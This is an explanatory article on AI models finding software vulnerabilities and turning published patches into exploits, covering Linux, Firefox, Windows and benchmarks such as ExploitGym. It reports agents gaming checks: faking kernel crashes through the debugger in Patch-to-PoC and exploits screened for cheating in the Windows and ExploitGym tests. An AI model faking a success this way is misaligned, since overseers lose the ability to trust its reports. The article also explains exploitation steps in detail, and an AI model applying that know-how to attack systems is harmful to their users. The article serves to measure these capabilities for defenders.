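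### An old browser inside another product

Many desktop applications are partly made of web pages, which they display with their own copy of the Chrome browser's engine. That copy can be older than the version in Chrome.

A researcher at the security firm Hacktron tested this on the chat application Discord, whose bundled engine was at version 138, nine major versions behind. He could easily find missing fixes by listing every CVE between versions 138 and 147, but choosing one that would lead to an exploit was hard. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* recounts that Claude Opus read the fixes and suggested candidates, then, over 22 sessions, tried 27 approaches that failed. The model couldn't exploit one flaw that the researcher already knew how to exploit. The researcher eventually picked the flaw himself.

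The attack eventually opened a calculator, a traditional and harmless way to show that an exploit can run code. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* reports a cost of $2,283 for 2.3 billion tokens, plus about 20 hours of human work to help the model when it got stuck. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the human work would have cost nearly as much as the tokens.

The chosen flaw was also present in engines much newer than Discord's. It still existed in Chrome 146, and Google fixed it in Chrome 147 on 7 April 2026, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. An application could therefore be one version behind, rather than nine, and still have the flaw.

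### One new flaw in a hundred runs

In the remaining cases, the model had no fix to start from. The early landmark is a 2025 experiment with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Heelan tested the model on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a use-after-free there by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too.

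The model had no tools and couldn't run anything. Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code, a short description of ksmbd and the attackers it faces, and an instruction to look for use-after-free errors. He also urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. In 100 runs of the same request, the model found the known flaw in 8, reported no bug in 66 and gave a false report in 28. (These add up to 102, so at least one count is slightly wrong.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Sonnet 3.5 in none.

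This set-up made the task slightly easier for the models. Heelan supplied the function that handles a login request and the functions it calls, three levels deep, because the known flaw required that depth. Someone who didn't already know the flaw wouldn't know how many levels to include.

He then gave o3 the code for all the request types together, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw once. But the other reports included a flaw that Heelan didn't know about, in the code that logs a user out. One connection could free a user's data while another connection to the same session was still using it. Kernel developers fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-37899.

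The report also showed that his proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate, because it would have left a short interval in which a second connection could still use the freed data. He went back through o3's earlier reports and found that some contained the same mistake, while others identified the problem.

The result depended on Heelan reading the output, which he estimated contained about 50 useless reports for every useful one. An expert who enjoys this work can tolerate that ratio, but a maintainer who received all the reports would probably stop reading them.

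### Letting the model run the program

By early 2026, Anthropic's researchers were giving models a computer on which to run the code, which o3 had lacked in that experiment. They also focused on memory errors, partly because a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer can detect when a model has triggered one.

The model still has to come up with an input that triggers the flaw. One flaw from Anthropic's February work was in CGIF, a small library that writes GIF images. Triggering it took an understanding of GIF compression and a very specific sequence of operations. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic said fuzzers could have exercised every line and every branch of the library without finding it.

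Work on the Firefox browser in the same period had a stronger outside check. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a later Anthropic report (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that the team submitted 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, all of which were real. If both figures come from the same exercise, only about one in five of these bugs counted as a vulnerability. A memory checker can't show whether an attacker would gain anything from the errors it detects.

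Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used the same model on the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of his talk at a security conference, describes his simple setup, a short script that went through the source files one by one. For each file, the script started a fresh copy of the model, asked it to find a vulnerability, and gave it a hint to look at that file. Without the hint, the copies would have kept finding the same few flaws.

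The flaw that Carlini presented was in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The server could try to store a reply of up to 1,056 bytes in a space of 112 bytes. The programmer who wrote that code in 2003 chose 112 because it fit the largest reply at the time, and noted that locking would be added later. Replies about locks turned out to be much longer. Spotting the problem requires knowing how two clients can interact with one server, which probably helps explain why nobody noticed it for more than 22 years.

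The article's search for kernel flaws that Carlini had either fixed himself or reported turned up five, all confirmed. Carlini said he had several hundred more crashes that he hadn't had time to check, and he refused to send them to the maintainers unchecked. These may include duplicates, harmless crashes and serious holes, in unknown proportions. The article doesn't give the cost or the number of runs. Carlini also tried Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which were released some months before Opus 4.6 and found only a small fraction of what it did.

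### OpenBSD and FFmpeg

The best-documented searches used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model had already rated each source file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. The researchers started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-rated.

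Each agent read code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and then either reported a flaw with a proof of concept or reported that there was none. Another copy of the model reviewed the reports and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial. Finally, professional human testers validated the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

The best-known result is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. It let anyone on the network crash, but not take over, an OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections, the standard kind on the internet. The error was in code, added in 1998, that tracks which data has arrived. The code checked the end of a range of data but not its start. This was normally harmless, but an extreme value made two comparisons true that should never both be true, and the system then tried to write to memory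 that wasn't there. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the flaw.

In FFmpeg, a library that handles video for a large share of online services, the model found a flaw in the code for H.264, a widely used video format. The program numbered the pieces of each frame and stored the numbers in a table that could hold values only up to 65,535, but its counter could go far beyond that. The table also used 65,535 to mean "no piece here", so in a frame with enough pieces, the program could not tell a real piece with that number from an empty entry. The mismatch dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg heavily since then, but ordinary videos have only a handful of pieces per frame, and random changes to them are unlikely to produce a frame with 65,536.

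Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and doubt that it would be easy to exploit. It is notable because it went undetected for so long. In tests on published flaws, a model may remember the answer from its training data, but nobody had published anything about these two flaws, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

In April, outsiders could not assess most of the team's other finds because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. For some, the researchers published a cryptographic fingerprint of a private report so that they can later prove what they had and when. They also report that human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sends its most serious reports to reviewers first, so this agreement is weaker evidence about the thousands of findings still waiting for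 review.

### Why the $50 figure misleads

The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

| What is being priced | Cost |
|---|---|
| The run that found the OpenBSD flaw | under $50 |
| An average run | under $20 |
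| An average finding, if the "several dozen" others were about 50 | about $400 |
| The whole search | under $20,000 |

Someone with $50 could afford two or three average runs. If every run had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of finding this flaw, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.3% for three runs and 63% for 1,000, so a team that repeated the entire search would miss the flaw more than a third of the time. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, or $60,000.

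Even these figures are uncertain, because a single success in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. The runs also differed, since each agent concentrated on a different file. The agent that got the right file may have had an excellent chance of success, and most of the other 999 may have had none.

When a backport is missing, the published fix makes most of this search unnecessary. Heelan's experiment gives a rough idea of how much searching that saves. Given 3,300 relevant lines, o3 read about 340,000 tokens of code for each time it found the known flaw. Given 12,000 lines, it read 10 million, about 30 times as many, but this second figure rests on one success, so the true ratio could be quite different. The $20,000 is a fair price for finding an unknown flaw in a large system, but looking for a flaw with a public fix probably costs much closer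 to the $50.

None of these prices includes labor. Anthropic paid contractors to validate reports by hand, and its researchers built the scaffold and chose the targets. The prices also exclude searches of other projects that found nothing worth publishing. The FFmpeg search cost roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs, a similar price per run to the OpenBSD search, but both projects appear in the report because the results were interesting. The average project may well cost more per serious flaw. However, the OpenBSD search also produced dozens of other findings, so assigning its full cost to one flaw overstates the price for a defender who wants to fix everything.

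### Finds by security firms

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful, so flaws found by other organisations are useful evidence. These organisations have now found quite a few in the Linux kernel, but they often have a product to sell too, and their accounts tend to be vague about how the work went.

GhostLock, or CVE-2026-43499, is a use-after-free in the code that Linux programs use to take turns with shared data, and it had been in the kernel since 2011. Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* reports that the firm Nebula Security found it with VEGA, its AI research platform. An ordinary user could gain full control in about five seconds, and the exploit reportedly worked 97% of the time. Kernel developers have fixed the flaw, which confirms that it was real. GhostLock is good evidence that an old, serious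 flaw was still there to be found, but much weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because the article doesn't name the model behind VEGA, give a cost or explain what Nebula's researchers did themselves.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for finding RefluXFS, a flaw in the XFS filesystem that also gives an ordinary user full control. Linux Pro Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered* (2026) says the security firm Qualys discovered it in a research project using Claude Mythos Preview. Schmalbach's *Qualys Says Claude Mythos Preview Helped Find CVE-2026-64600 in Linux XFS* relays the firm's more modest description of a manual audit workflow that included the model. Both can be accurate, but the first suggests far less human work than the second.

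Tencent's *SCTPhantom* (2026) describes an 18-year-old use-after-free in SCTP, a less common alternative to TCP. Tencent credits its system, Corvus AI, with turning an initial finding into a reproducible vulnerability and showing that it led to full control of the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* reports that a researcher at the firm Theori found the kernel flaw, called Copy Fail, using the company's code-analysis tool.

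These cases are good evidence that others besides Anthropic can get such results. They don't show how often such searches succeed, because nobody publishes the ones that failed.

### A remote attack on Linux

GhostLock, RefluXFS and Copy Fail all require an account on the machine. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic announced a more serious attack, which takes control of a Linux server over a network without a password or any action by a user. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes it as one of five attacks that an unreleased research model developed over several months. The others target Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows.

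The flaw, CVE-2026-98432, is a use-after-free in the kernel's handling of TCP connections. It has been there since version 4.4. The target in the demonstration was a server that accepted multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. The attack made the server run a command as administrator.

Claude's finished exploit for the Linux kernel took 53 minutes to run, about 48 to learn where the kernel was in memory and five to take control. The published figures don't cover the time and money the model spent finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Some coverage gives the wrong impression of the speed, such as *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* (2026), whose headline translates as "Claude AI hacked the Linux kernel in 53 minutes".

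The model worked with many agents in parallel, some reading code and others looking for ways around a program's defences. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi*, Anthropic said the model needed few initial instructions and little human help, but didn't explain how much its researchers contributed at each stage.

Outsiders can confirm that the flaw is real. The kernel's CVE team published it on 15 October, as ASCII's *Linuxに深刻度9.8の脆弱性、認証なしでroot権限奪取 AnthropicのAIが攻撃を実証* reports, and kernel developers fixed it in the mainline and stable branches. Anthropic's account is the only evidence for the working exploit and the model's independence, because the company has released neither the exploit nor the model. Keeping the exploit private is sensible while servers remain unpatched, but it prevents others from repeating the test.

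The flaw's severity is also disputed. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat, which makes a major commercial Linux distribution, gave it 5.9, on the grounds that an attacker must win a difficult race between two processor cores. But an attacker can keep trying, because a lost race only makes one connection fail and doesn't crash the machine, as IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* points out.

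The flaw was fixed upstream before Anthropic announced it, but some Linux distributions took longer to patch it. On 29 October, two weeks after the CVE appeared, ASCII found that Ubuntu still listed several of its versions as vulnerable or awaiting a fix, and *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* reported that Red Hat had postponed its own patch. The upstream fix was already public by then.

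## How does a model turn a published fix into an exploit?

An attacker who starts from a published fix knows roughly where the flaw is. The remaining work has five stages: read what the developers changed, infer what could go wrong without the change, find an input that triggers the fault, use the fault to gain limited control over memory, and extend that to full control despite the system's defences.

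### Reading the change

A flaw in ipset shows how much a small fix can reveal. Ipset is a part of the Linux kernel that lets an administrator write one firewall rule for a list of internet addresses. The public description, in OSV's *CVE-2024-53141* (2024), is hard to follow because it describes two values as "slightly swapped" and adds that "it seems that the vulnerability occurs". But it also states that the developers added a missing range check, and the code change shows exactly where.

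One type of ipset list covers a continuous range of addresses and stores one bit for each, showing whether it is on the list. To find the right bit, the kernel subtracts the first address in the range from the address it is adding. When a user adds a whole block of addresses at once, the kernel rounds the given address down to the start of its block. Carlini and colleagues explain that the old code checked that the address was in range before rounding it down, and afterwards rechecked only the upper end of the range.

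Suppose a list covers 10.0.0.200 to 10.0.0.255, using one bit for each of the 56 addresses, and a user asks to add the block of 256 addresses that contains 10.0.0.200. That address passes the check because it is the first in the list's range. The kernel then rounds it down to 10.0.0.0, which is 200 addresses before the list starts. The bit's position should be −200, but the kernel stores it as a 16-bit number that can't be negative, so it wraps around to 65,536 − 200 = 65,336. The kernel then changes the bit at that position, far past the end of the 56-bit list.

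The fix checks the lower end after the rounding. The harder part is working out which requests the new check rejects and what the old code did with them.

The first report of this flaw also understated it. A fuzzer had found the flaw with the help of a memory checker, which flags the first forbidden access. That access was a read, so the report described the flaw as an out-of-bounds read. But the old code then wrote to the same place, which let an attacker flip individual bits in memory that belonged to something else. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview used this limited ability to gain administrator rights.

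### From the change to a crash

*Patch-to-PoC* measured how often a model could use a Linux kernel fix to crash the unpatched kernel. It used 100 flaws that people had already exploited in kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for working attacks on the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the researchers gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the fix and a virtual machine with the kernel from one commit before the fix. The agent could read the source code, run programs and use a debugger, but it had no internet access. It crashed the kernel with 56 of the flaws. Including failures, the agent took an average of about 19 minutes and $4 per flaw.

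The agent rarely failed because it couldn't get the kernel to run the relevant code. In 29 of the failed runs, it had set the debugger to pause the kernel at chosen points in the code, and the kernel reached at least one of those points every time. More often, the agent misunderstood the flaw. The researchers studied 13 flaws that it never triggered under any conditions, and for eight of them they blamed a wrong or incomplete explanation of the cause. In one case, the agent kept trying to corrupt the kind of kernel object that the fix and its message pointed to, but the known exploit corrupted a related object that neither the fix nor the message mentioned.

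The agent also had difficulty with timing, triggering only 29% of the flaws that depend on a race between two operations, compared with 64% of the others.

Commit messages helped the agent a lot. When the researchers hid them and left only the code changes, the agent's successes fell from 56 to 39, whereas removing the debugger led to just one fewer success. Vague messages therefore slow attackers down a bit but don't stop them. Thirteen of the original messages didn't mention any problem that someone could trigger, and the agent still succeeded on six of those flaws.

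Models do better on simpler software. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fixes for 190 flaws in npm packages, the JavaScript components found in many websites and applications. The models received the fixing commit and the package's code but no vulnerability report. The table shows how many flaws they triggered with a plain request and with each of two tools. PoCGen, an older tool, guides the model with program analysis. PoCEvolve, the paper's own tool, examines failed attempts and rewrites the request.

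| Set-up | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Plain request, improved by PoCEvolve | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGen | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCGen, improved by PoCEvolve | 58.4% | 79.5% |

PoCGen more than doubled the weaker model's success rate but lowered the stronger model's. Evidently, a scaffold built to make up for a weaker model's shortcomings can hinder a stronger one. The best combination of model and scaffold cost about 12 cents and took 45 minutes per flaw.

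A model can turn a fix into an exploit before most users hear of the flaw. Tran and colleagues found that the fix came before the CVE in 97.1% of 26,803 CVEs with a fix on GitHub, by a median of 18 days. About 70% of the fixes included no test files, so defenders often had no ready-made way to check whether they were affected.

### From a crash to control

A crash proves that the flaw is real, but an attacker needs to control what the flaw does. Modern systems make this difficult. The Linux kernel, for example, can load at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can write to any address still doesn't know which one to choose. A second flaw that leaks some of the kernel's memory can reveal where to write. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain full control.

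They expect defences that slow an attacker down without blocking the attack to lose much of their value. These defences add so many tedious steps that a person may give up, but models can get through such steps quickly. Protections that create a hard barrier should last longer. In April 2026, the kernel's combined defences still held against attacks over a network. Mythos Preview found many memory errors that a remote attacker could trigger, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. In October, Anthropic announced a remote attack, developed by a newer research model, that did get past those defences.

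### Why trial and error works well here

A model can check whether an attempt worked without an expert's help, by seeing whether the system crashes or an ordinary user gains administrator rights. With a published fix, the model can also run each input on the fixed version to rule out unrelated crashes. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the agent's successful runs took 4.9 attempts on average, and only about one in ten of those runs worked on the first attempt.

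A pass-or-fail result can also hide progress. Tran and colleagues describe a flaw that made a package hang on certain text. To trigger it, a program had to use the right pattern, repeat it enough times and call the package correctly. Three failed attempts each got some of this right, but the results didn't show which parts were correct, and the model sometimes dropped a correct part while repairing another. To address this, PoCEvolve has the model review each failed attempt before the next one, assessing what information it used and what it lacked.

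In four *Patch-to-PoC* cases, the agent appeared to succeed but had produced a fake crash by using the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. The researchers found this in the logs and counted those cases as failures.

A model can make many attempts in parallel, but the benefit levels off. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the first run succeeded on 56 of 100 flaws and the second on 52. If all the flaws had been equally difficult and only luck had decided the outcome, the two runs together should have covered about 79 (1 − 0.44 × 0.48 = 0.79). They covered 63. A third run on the remaining flaws added one more, and further runs added none. Repetition helps with flaws that a model can solve some of the time, but the model seems unable to solve many of the others.

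### Firefox: 18 patches, eight exploits

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested the whole process of turning a fix into an exploit. The researchers began with 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. They gave each model the public code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program with and without the fix. They removed the developers' test for the flaw, which might have revealed how to trigger it, and gave the models no internet access.

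Six models each had three tries at each of 18 flaws, with a limit of three million tokens per try. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced a proof of concept for 14 of them. It finished the first in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced 11, and the older Opus 4.5 produced two.

The researchers then had the models turn these crashes into exploits. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code shouldn't be able to reach, and it had to fail on the fixed version. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight flaws, Opus 4.8 with two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with one each, and the other models with none.

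Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In a separate test with 50 tries per flaw, it produced a proof of concept on every try for seven of the 18 flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were finished in roughly 12 hours. These times include only the fastest successful try at each stage, with work on all the flaws counted as if it ran in parallel. Running the tries one after another would take much longer.

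Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and the median wait for these 18 fixes was 19 days. An attacker with this model could have had the first exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix. This timeline is reconstructed, because all the fixes had been public for at least 90 days when the researchers used them.

The exploits ran against the JavaScript engine on its own. A complete browser runs that engine inside a sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over the engine. To control a user's computer, an attacker would usually need at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox.

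### Windows: 21 patches, no source code

Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026 that could all let an ordinary user gain more rights. The models received the old and new versions, decompiled code for the old one, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public advisory. The models tested their attempted exploits on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows Server 2025.

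| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: proof of concept, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: code execution, of 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control, of 21 | 8 | 0 |

The models could cause crashes even without source code. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused 13 each. Mythos Preview caused 18 in less than six hours, the first after 31 minutes, for about $2,200 in model fees. Only Mythos Preview gained full control. In several tries, Opus 4.8 became able to read and write the kernel's memory and found the kernel's location, but it couldn't combine these steps.

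The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. For each one, the researchers recompiled the program, ran it on a fresh machine, and used a separate model to check for cheating, such as replacing the command that reports the current user. The rules allowed configuration changes that Microsoft documents for administrators, so some exploits may depend on settings that many machines don't use.

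Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, but a crash doesn't contradict such a rating. The model also gained full control through one flaw that Microsoft had put in the lowest group, "Exploitation Unlikely", which is better evidence against the ratings.

Xiao and colleagues' Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and more than half of the patches in both of their tests led to no exploit. These results fall short of their conclusion that one person can now turn "a month's worth of patches into working exploits in a single afternoon".

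All of the public models ran with their safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do. An ordinary customer who asked for the same work might be refused.

### Is this faster than people?

The model probably writes exploits faster than people do, but the study had no human participants, so Xiao and colleagues compare it with past cases. The WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. The security firm Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of the 25 N-days it examined took a month or more to exploit.

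These figures measure how long it took for an attack or exploit to appear, not how long somebody spent writing it. WannaCry is an especially poor comparison because its makers reused a leaked exploit, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, that was older than the patch. Carlini and colleagues report a more direct estimate from expert testers, who said that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken weeks. This estimate is still an opinion because nobody timed the experts on the same flaws.

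### A hundred known Linux flaws

Two months before the N-day study appeared, Carlini and colleagues described a similar experiment on Linux. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick those that looked exploitable. It picked 40. They then asked it to write a local privilege escalation exploit for each, combining flaws if necessary, with no human help after the first prompt. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

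Success rates depend heavily on how many weak candidates are removed before counting. The model exploited "more than half" of the 40 flaws it chose, which means at least 21, but the researchers don't give the exact number. That could be as low as 21% of the original 100. The model never tried the other 60, some of which may be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how well it chose. In Shehada and Qian's Android results, the 17 exploits are 11% of the flaws tested but 45% of those the model could trigger.

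The team published full accounts of two exploits that it thought "best demonstrate the model's capabilities". One used the ipset flaw. The other started from a flaw in how the kernel schedules network traffic and was harder because it required several flaws. It took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues note that both exploits need permission to manage the machine's network settings, which most well-secured systems don't give to ordinary users. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53141*, ordinary users of its Linux distribution can give themselves this permission through a feature called user namespaces.

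The model may also have memorized other people's work. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that in a few cases it referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw. *CVE-2024-53141 an OOB write vulnerability in Netfilter ipset* (u1f383, 2025) described an exploit for the ipset flaw 15 months before Anthropic published its own account. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. Most of those flaws were still secret in April, so outsiders couldn't check the comparison.

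*Patch-to-PoC* tested directly whether its agent relied on memory of its training data. The agent triggered 58.6% of the 58 flaws fixed before that data ended and 52.4% of the 42 fixed later. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real gap of 15 percentage points. Tran and colleagues argue that memory would have helped the simpler methods just as much as PoCEvolve. That supports their claim that PoCEvolve is an improvement, but memory could still have inflated the 85.3%, since the flaws are public and some are years old.

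The Windows results are the best evidence that models can do this work without remembering the answer, because all 21 flaws date from after the models' training data ended. But whether a model remembers the answer may not matter to an attacker. If a distribution has missed a fix from 2024, the model can use anything published about the flaw since then.

### When the target is a different copy

Most of these tests gave the model the software as it was shortly before the developers fixed it. A copy that is missing a backport may be years older than that, or somebody may have modified it. The explanation of the flaw usually still applies to such a copy, but the route to the faulty code and the memory layout that an exploit relies on may be different. Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling the kernel with different settings would be enough to break the exploits they published. Red Hat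 says that the existing demonstration of the ipset flaw doesn't work on version 8 of its distribution and would need "complex tuning" first.

The attacker also has no fixed version of the downstream copy to compare with the vulnerable one when testing. An attacker with the source code could make one by applying the fix, but that means doing the backport that the maintainers missed.

The closest test of whether models can adapt exploits to older code is *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which examined web software written in Python. It confirmed flaws in 149 versions older than any that four vulnerability databases listed as affected. The original proof of concept worked unchanged on only 22 of them. For the other 127, the researchers asked nine models to adapt it, each in two scaffolds.

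The best combination, which used Opus 4.6, succeeded in 58.3% of cases. No combination solved more than 37.9% of the hardest cases, where the original route no longer led to the flaw and the model had to find another. In one example, the original attack used a page that didn't exist in the older version of Zope, a system for building websites, but another page had the same flaw. The model checked several wrong pages, ignored a redirect that pointed to the right one, and concluded that the version was safe.

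Stronger models made this kind of mistake less often. When they failed, they more often had the right approach but couldn't finish or confirm the attack. In one case, Opus 4.6 correctly adapted an attack that fills a server's memory, but measured the wrong program's memory and concluded that the server wasn't vulnerable.

In most missing-backport cases, the attacker has the fix but not necessarily a working proof of concept. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested a similar situation. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the advisory, the fix, the older source code and an automatic check for success, but withheld the proof of concept and the instructions for setting up its environment. Without them, the model's success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. Because both were withheld together, it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the missing proof of concept. Each model also had only one try per case, and newer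 models would probably do better.

Python web software differs from an operating system kernel, and an old release differs from a vendor's hand-edited copy. Shehada and Qian's 17 Android exploits show that models can carry a fix from the main Linux kernel to a downstream one. Measuring how much the differences between copies protect users would require giving a model the same flaws in both the upstream kernel and a vendor's edited version. Anthropic's two experiments also did not cover partial backports, where the model would have to notice which part of a change is missing.

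An attacker who is adapting an exploit to a missing backport also has more time. The Firefox and Windows results are alarming partly because the work took hours, while users take days or weeks to install a patch. Fixes for the Android flaws typically took months to reach Pixel phones, so a model that needed a month of failed attempts would still have finished before the fix arrived.

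## How well do models write exploits in controlled tests?

The success rates of the experiments above are hard to compare because each experiment used different flaws and rules. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and the same automatic check. Several benchmarks cover vulnerabilities and exploits, and scores on most of them rose steeply during 2026. These benchmarks differ in what the model receives at the start, which defences are on and what counts as success, so a high score on one may be a poor guide to performance on another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82% on one benchmark and 13% on another that shares many of its flaws.

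### Reproducing a known crash

The high score comes from *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives the vulnerable source code and a text description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of concept that triggers it. An attempt usually succeeds if a memory checker reports a crash. The model doesn't have to do anything beyond causing the crash, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can get past defences against exploits.

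In mid-2025 the best models succeeded on about 20% of the flaws in CyberGym. A year later, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted security professionals), 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. These scores are now too close together to separate the strongest models. Some of the remaining tasks may also be unsolvable, because changes in supporting software have made CyberGym's old test programs hard to rebuild faithfully.

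*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 920 flaws in 139 projects and also covers finding and repairing the flaws.

### From a crash to running code

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step after CyberGym. The model gets an input that already triggers a flaw, along with a description of the flaw, the source code and the compiled program, and must write a working exploit. By default, it doesn't get the fix. The benchmark has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel.

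To pass, an exploit has to run code with rights it shouldn't have and use them to read a newly generated secret. Another model reads the log to check that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Each model got one two-hour try per flaw with the standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off, of 898 | Still solved with defences on |
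|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |

Most of the 520 ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, so comparing the two benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to exploit a flaw than to trigger it. GPT-5.5 could trigger about 82% of CyberGym's flaws. It exploited 71 of the 520 programs, or 14%, even though it already had the triggering input and the defences were off.

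Some of that gap is due to the flaws rather than the models, because many memory errors are useless to an attacker. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. All the models in the study together, including some with six hours per task, exploited 239, so at least that many are exploitable, or about 27%.

The defences blocked most of the exploits, but the proportion varied with the software. Of Mythos Preview's exploits, 17 of the 38 for V8 still worked with the defences on, compared with only 25 of the 107 for ordinary programs. In one V8 case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed a special debugging build but caused only an error message in the normal one. It worked out the type of bug behind the crash and managed to run its own code, but it failed when the defences were on.

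In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. Mythos Preview had a far higher success rate in Carlini and colleagues' Linux experiment, described in the previous section, but there it chose which flaws to exploit. ExploitGym assigned the flaws and set a two-hour limit. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks near the end, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within the first 30 minutes.

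GPT-5.5's successful tries cost $23 each on average, but its tries on all 898 flaws cost about $31,000 in total, or roughly $260 for each exploit. Like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, the $23 figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of failed tries.

The published scores also leave out some successful attacks. Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but its score is 157 because it used a different flaw from the one provided in the other 69. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw 90 times. The 157 figure is the right one for judging how much one missing fix helps an attacker, but 226 is the better measure of danger to a program as a whole, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

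### ExploitGym scores since May

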